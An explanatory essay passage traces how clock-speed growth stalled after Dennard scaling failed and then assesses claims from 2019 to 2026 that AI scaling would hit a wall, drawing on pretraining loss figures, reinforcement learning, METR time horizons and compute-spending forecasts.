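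Two other inventions helped with speed and power. Strained silicon, introduced in the mid-2000s, has a slightly distorted crystal that lets current flow more easily. AnandTech expected it to add up to 35% more speed at the same power. The FinFET, which reached production in 2012, has a channel that stands up like a fin with the gate on both sides. This gives the gate better control of the channel, which brings S closer to 60 mV. If S falls from 90 to 70 mV, a threshold of 315 mV can drop to 245 mV without increasing leakage, and the supply voltage can fall a little too.

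These gains come once, while Dennard's rule needs a similar cut in voltage every generation. Rieger calculated that, beyond the saving from smaller dimensions, the energy of a switch fell by a factor of 2.25 every two years between 1995 and 2000, but by a factor of only 1.11 every two years between 2010 and 2017. AnandTech had concluded in 2005 that the new materials would reduce leakage to a nuisance. Chips kept shrinking, but clock speeds did not start climbing again.

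### Who saw it coming

Dennard and his co-authors described the weak point in 1974. They wrote that a transistor's behaviour below the threshold "does not scale as desired", and that anyone designing for room temperature had to accept this. They were mainly concerned about memory chips. In 1995 Dennard, Bijan Davari and Ghavam Shahidi published guidelines for the years up to 2004. They discussed both kinds of leakage and expected neither to cause much trouble in that period. This forecast was remarkably accurate, although 2004 was also just the year their guidelines ended.

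Borkar calculated in 1999, when a processor used 100 watts, that existing trends would raise this to about 2,000 watts by 2010, or 10,000 if voltage stopped falling. He used these figures to argue, correctly, that power would become the main limit on performance, and did not expect anyone to build such a processor. He recommended smaller chips and further cuts in voltage, but the leakage he had calculated soon ruled out most of the voltage cuts.

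His colleague Paul Packan published a different warning in *Science* that year. The Register's *Intel admits founder's Law on its last legs* (1999) summarized it as saying that transistors would soon consist of fewer than 100 atoms each, too few for designers to control. The Register noted in response that earlier claims that chips would stop improving had proved false, as had Malthus's forecast that food would run out, but it accepted that some ultimate limit existed.

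The industry's own roadmap for 1999 looked just as bleak. Its tables marked proven solutions in white, promising ones in yellow and problems that nobody knew how to solve in red, according to SpaceNews. There was so much red around the 100 nm generation that engineers called it the "red brick wall". They expected to reach it by 2005, and the roadmap's 2001 edition moved the date up to as early as 2003.

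Chipmakers were selling 90 nm processors by 2004, and density kept growing, but clock speeds stalled at about the same time. The red brick wall prediction was therefore another false alarm about density, although its timing was about right for clock speeds.

### A forecast for 2010

In 1989 Pat Gelsinger and his colleagues forecast that the processor of 2000 would run at over 250 MHz. By the end of 2000 Intel was selling a 1.5 GHz Pentium 4, so Gelsinger, then a senior engineer at Intel, had reason to be bold in February 2001. *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001) forecast a billion transistors, a clock speed of 20 to 30 GHz and a trillion operations a second for 2010. Intel's fastest desktop processor in early 2010 was the Core i7-980X.

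| | Forecast for 2010 | Core i7-980X |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 1 billion | 1.17 billion |
| Clock speed | 20–30 GHz | 3.33 GHz |
| Operations per second | 1 trillion | about 0.16 trillion (peak, single-precision arithmetic) |

The predicted transistor count was very accurate, but the predicted clock speed was six to nine times too high. Comparing the forecast with a different processor changes little, since even IBM's z196, a mainframe chip from the same year, ran at only 5.2 GHz. Graphics processors did reach Gelsinger's trillion operations a second on time. In 2010, Nvidia's GTX 480 could do about 1.3 trillion a second, using hundreds of small arithmetic units running at 1.4 GHz.

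Gelsinger knew that power was a limit, but this did not lead him to a good forecast of when that limit would take effect. In the same paper he plotted the power that future processors would need, called it prohibitively large, and wrote that "business as usual" would not work. He also proposed the remedies that Intel later adopted, several processors on one chip and special-purpose circuits. Yet doubling every two years from 1.5 GHz would have given about 34 GHz in 2010, and his clock speed forecast was only modestly lower. Perhaps he meant the figure as a goal, since this was a conference address by an Intel manager.

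Lindy's law would not have done much better. Clock speeds had been growing rapidly since 1986, so in 2001 the median version of the law implied about a 63% chance (15/(15 + 9)) that this growth would last until 2010.

### Intel changes course

In 2002 Intel was still talking about taking the Pentium 4 design to 10 GHz. But in May 2004 it cancelled Tejas, the next Pentium 4, and a related server chip called Jayhawk. Burt (2004) reported in *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon* that Intel instead brought forward chips with two cores, each a complete processor. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked the decision to power consumption and to trouble making high-frequency chips at 90 nm.

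An Intel spokesman told IT World Canada that engineering difficulties had nothing to do with the cancellation, and that dual-core chips had become the better business. But the *New York Times* reporter John Markoff, quoted in MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004), wrote that Intel had publicly acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall", which is hard to reconcile with the spokesman's account. Later that year Intel also dropped its fastest planned Pentium 4 and stayed at 3.8 GHz. Gruener, in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, noted that this ended a 25-year run in which clock speeds had risen more than 750-fold.

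The roadmap took longer to change. The 2005 edition still had clock speeds rising by about 17% a year through 2022. The 2007 edition cut this to 8% and, for the first time, listed the maximum power of a chip among the reasons. Starting from the 4.7 GHz given for 2007, 17% annual growth leads to about 50 GHz in 2022, and 8% to about 15 GHz. The fastest desktop processors of 2022 reached just under 6 GHz, so even the lower figure was more than twice too high. The roadmap described such numbers as targets, which makes them weaker evidence of what engineers believed. Still, the revision came three years after Intel cancelled Tejas.

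### What replaced faster clocks

The case for several cores rests partly on a rule of thumb from Fred Pollack, another Intel engineer, that a processor's performance grows with the square root of its area. Doubling the area of a single core makes it about 1.4 times faster, while a second core can nearly double the work done. Extra cores can also save power. Two cores at half the clock speed can do the work of one at full speed, and if the slower clock lets the voltage fall by 20%, the pair uses 64% of the power (2 × 0.8² × 0.5).

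This helps only when a program can be split into parts that run at the same time. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, 64 cores speed it up by a factor of 1/(0.1 + 0.9/64), or less than nine, and no number of cores can speed it up more than tenfold. Heat also remained a problem, and processors now slow down or switch off parts of themselves to stay cool.

Specialised chips do more computation per watt because they are designed for a narrower range of tasks. Rieger puts their advantage over conventional processors at 10- to 100-fold or more on suitable tasks. The main example is the graphics processor, whose thousands of small arithmetic units are also suited to training neural networks. Such work lost little when clock speeds stopped rising.

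Ordinary sequential programs had once sped up with every new processor without being rewritten, and they lost much of this benefit. The textbook chapter *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019) gives growth rates for single-processor performance, and the last column of the table below compounds them over ten years.

| Period | Growth per year | Improvement over ten years at that rate |
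|---|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 66-fold |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 8-fold |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | about 3-fold at most |
| Since 2015 | 3.5% | 1.4-fold |

Clock speeds grew by almost 40% a year in the first of these periods and by less than 2% a year afterwards. Besides heat, performance slowed because designers were running out of instructions that one core could carry out at the same time, and because memory speed had fallen far behind processor speed. Gelsinger noted that a single read from main memory had once taken as long as a few instructions, and by 2001 took as long as hundreds.

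Rieger suggests that the decade or so of Dennard scaling may have been an anomaly. He estimates that a broader measure, performance per watt and per dollar, improved about 2.9-fold every two years before the early 1990s, when chipmakers still kept the voltage at 5 volts. The two-year improvement rose to between 7- and 10-fold in the late 1990s, and was between 2.4- and 4.7-fold from 2010 to 2017.

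## Claims that AI scaling would stall, 2019 to 2026

After clock speeds stalled, graphics processors kept getting better at the arithmetic that neural networks use, and AI developers bought many more of them each year. By 2019 the largest training runs were growing so fast that people in the field began to ask what would stop the growth, and the earliest prominent answer was that training would become too expensive.

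### Money, method and data

Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, told Wired in December 2019 that the cost of the top experiments was rising tenfold each year. He said an experiment might already cost seven figures but would not reach nine or ten, because nobody could afford that. He expected the field to "hit the wall" at some point, and said that in many ways it already had.

Pesenti was right that costs could not keep growing tenfold a year, which would have taken them from $1 million in 2019 to $10 trillion in 2026. But he was wrong about the ceiling. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of training GPT-4, released in 2023, at more than $100 million, which is nine figures. Budgets have grown a great deal since. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute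 and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though these sums cover all of the company's computing, not a single training run. Pesenti had treated what a company would pay in 2019 as a fixed limit, much as the lithography experts of 1977 had treated their lenses.

Neil Thompson and three colleagues made a more careful version of the argument in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). From the results of more than a thousand papers, they found that progress in areas such as image recognition and translation had depended heavily on extra compute, and they concluded that progress along those lines was becoming unsustainable. In a later article they estimated that halving an error rate took more than 500 times the compute. They expected progress to continue if researchers found much more efficient methods. Researchers did find them, and companies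 also paid for more compute than Thompson's group thought sensible, so the forecast is hard to count as failed.

Gary Marcus criticised deep learning itself in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022), the source of his objection about comprehension. The essay gave no date or threshold. If it meant that progress was about to stop, it was wrong, because GPT-4 followed a year later and was much more capable than its predecessors. In February 2025 Marcus said events had proved him right, pointing to Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of Grok 2 and still made mistakes in basic maths and spelling.

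*Will we run out of data?* (2022), by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, forecast that developers would use up the high-quality text before 2026. The forecast compared the growth of training sets with the stock of text that people have written. A 2024 revision put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens (word fragments) and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. By then researchers had learned that well-filtered web pages could replace much of the carefully edited text, and that a model can usefully read the same text several times. So part of the original limit reflected how developers used text at the time. Developers don't publish how much text they use, so nobody outside can say how much is left. But figures from two of the companies now show that models did not get worse at learning from text in 2026.

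### The pretraining slowdown of 2024

In November 2024, warnings about pretraining came from inside the companies. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might be no better at coding. Employees blamed a shortage of good text, and thought text generated by older models was making the new one resemble them.

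Days later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known believers in scaling, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he told a research conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet. By then he had founded a company with much less money than its rivals, so it suited him to say that scale was no longer enough, but he was also in a good position to know.

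OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) called it "our largest and best model for chat yet", but Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks", according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025) listed its price as $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price for GPT-4o and five times the price for o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

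Outsiders could only guess what had happened for two years, until OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5 on 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The loss is the error L in the scaling formula, measured here on code that the models had not seen in training. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives Anthropic's own losses and sets both companies' losses beside a capability score. The score is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. The table takes its figures for OpenAI's models from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology site 机器之心.

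| Model | Year | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The reports of 2024 were right that pretraining had slowed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and even GPT-4.5, an exception to the slowdown, cut the loss by only about 4%. Yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss.

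The word "wall" conflates two claims: that larger pretraining runs will bring smaller gains, and that capabilities will stop improving. The scaling law predicts smaller gains, so a developer's decision that the next tenfold increase in compute isn't worth the money is not evidence that the law has failed. Capabilities kept improving because developers had found another use for compute.

Progress in pretraining then sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) took the figures as confirmation of the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Toby Ord, who derived the Lindy formula, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.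 OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and the models don't all split text into tokens in the same way.

Anthropic's losses are only a partial check on OpenAI's because they come from a different test. The loss of Anthropic's released models fell by about 0.018 a year from March 2023 to February 2025 (from 0.313 to 0.279), then by about 0.023 a year to September 2026 (to 0.243). This supports a recovery in pretraining, but a much milder one than OpenAI's.

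### What developers did instead

The main change was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A model attempts a math or programming problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. This requires problems and a way to check the answers, but no new human text.

Models trained like this write out long chains of reasoning and do better when they reason for longer, so compute at answer time became another thing to scale. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, gave an extreme example from poker, where letting a program think about a hand for 20 seconds helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer. The gains usually run out at about the amount of reasoning the model did in training, but Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some recent models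 keep improving well beyond that.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably the first model in its line to use less training compute than its predecessor, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training for a smaller model. This change helped some tasks more than others, as did chipmakers' move from faster clocks to more cores, because those later stages include reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answer.

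Checking solutions also makes generated training data more useful. If a developer keeps only the correct ones, the remaining text is better on average than the model's usual output, which partly answers the complaint about Orion.

The remaining route was more efficient algorithms. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. Outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10^25, so these models used at most about five times as much compute. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the forecaster Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10^26 operations.

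Kaplan was arguing against Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss, so he had a reason to stress what the loss leaves out. But OpenAI's own figures for the losses of o1 and o3 support him. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it for experiments, generated data and reinforcement learning. The gains from better algorithms also depend on compute, because many improvements save little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which one technique gives a 1.1-fold saving at 10^20 operations and a fourfold saving at 10^25.

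### Fitting a bend to the curve

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 METR reported that the best model's horizon was about an hour and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In early 2026 a team at the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data and forecast that growth would flatten. The next model released had a time horizon well above their forecast, according to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*.

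The difficulty is partly mathematical. An S-shaped (logistic) curve for the horizon h at time t is

h = H / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where H is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date of the bend. Well before the bend the 1 hardly matters, and the curve is very nearly

h = H × e^(−rt₀) × e^(rt)

Early data can determine the growth rate r and the product H × e^(−rt₀), but not the ceiling H itself, because doubling H and moving the bend one doubling time later gives almost the same early curve. The estimate of H therefore depends on small fluctuations in the latest points. A bend is easier to measure once it has clearly begun, but noise in the results of a few models can look like a bend.

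In November 2026 METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. The best score on Epoch AI's index had also been rising by about 14 points a year for two years, according to Epoch's September 2026 estimate. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

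People disagree about why progress sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a METR assessment of Anthropic that found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to AI research probably explained most of the change. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues instead that the pace of improvement in OpenAI's models doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. The cause matters because gains from AI doing research might compound, whereas gains from a new training method can run out. The recovery in pretraining is weak evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation, because reinforcement learning has no effect on pretraining loss.

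Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that most forecasters had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with a strong record on other questions, were among those who missed by the most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed that by July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic.

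### What the sceptics got right

Some optimists made much worse predictions. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In 2024 Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus quotes both, and he was right that larger pretraining runs alone would not produce AI that capable. The companies conceded this when they turned to reinforcement learning.

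The faster fall in loss during 2026 doesn't refute him on this point. If Anthropic reached the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, much of its improvement must have come from better methods rather than larger runs. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much a run ten times larger would now improve a model.

In 2025 Marcus also doubted that reasoning models would do well outside mathematics and coding, where developers can produce huge amounts of verified data. Some evidence supports him. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from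 Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But METR also finds that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, which suggests that progress on them lags but has not stalled.

### Forecasts still open

The latest prominent warning repeats the arguments about data and cost. In November 2026 the panel behind Stanford's AI100 study, which assesses the field every five years, concluded that scaling is running short of new high-quality data and that compute for the leading models costs too much. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason to drive the next phase. This is close to Kaplan's account of what had already happened. The panel is probably right about where gains will come from, but it doesn't say when a slowdown would happen or how large it would be.

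*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, is easier to test. It predicted that growth in time horizons, which had risen from about threefold a year before 2024 to tenfold, would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning started from a small share of compute, so developers could increase it much faster than their budgets. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as total compute. By November 2026 growth had not slowed, but the forecast also covers 2027.

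Nesov argues that growth in compute must slow after about 2028. Compute has grown mainly because companies have spent more, and they cannot keep multiplying their spending. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year, and its spending is growing fourfold annually. At that rate, it would spend about $640 billion a year in late 2028 and $2.6 trillion a year in late 2029, about 8% of the present US economy. If spending levels off, compute can grow only as chips deliver more computation per dollar.

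Growth in AI computing capacity would slow sharply if spending stopped rising. Additions to the world's capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues, or tenfold every two and a half years. With flat spending and chips that deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, a tenfold increase would take almost seven years (ln 10/ln 1.4 = 6.8). It may take even longer, because AI chip sales fund much of the research that improves chips, and flat sales would limit that funding. Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, since researchers need compute to test their ideas.

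The date is the weak point because it depends on how much customers will pay for AI. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. If revenue keeps up, companies can keep raising their spending for longer, although not fourfold a year for many years. Kaplan's figures also suggest that a ceiling on compute would limit research budgets before it stopped any single training run.

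Pachocki, by contrast, expects further transformative capabilities once the loss on OpenAI's test reaches 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks another burst of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. An unreleased OpenAI model reached 0.732 in November 2026. If the loss keeps falling at the pace Cotra and Denain measured, it will reach 0.70 in early 2027.
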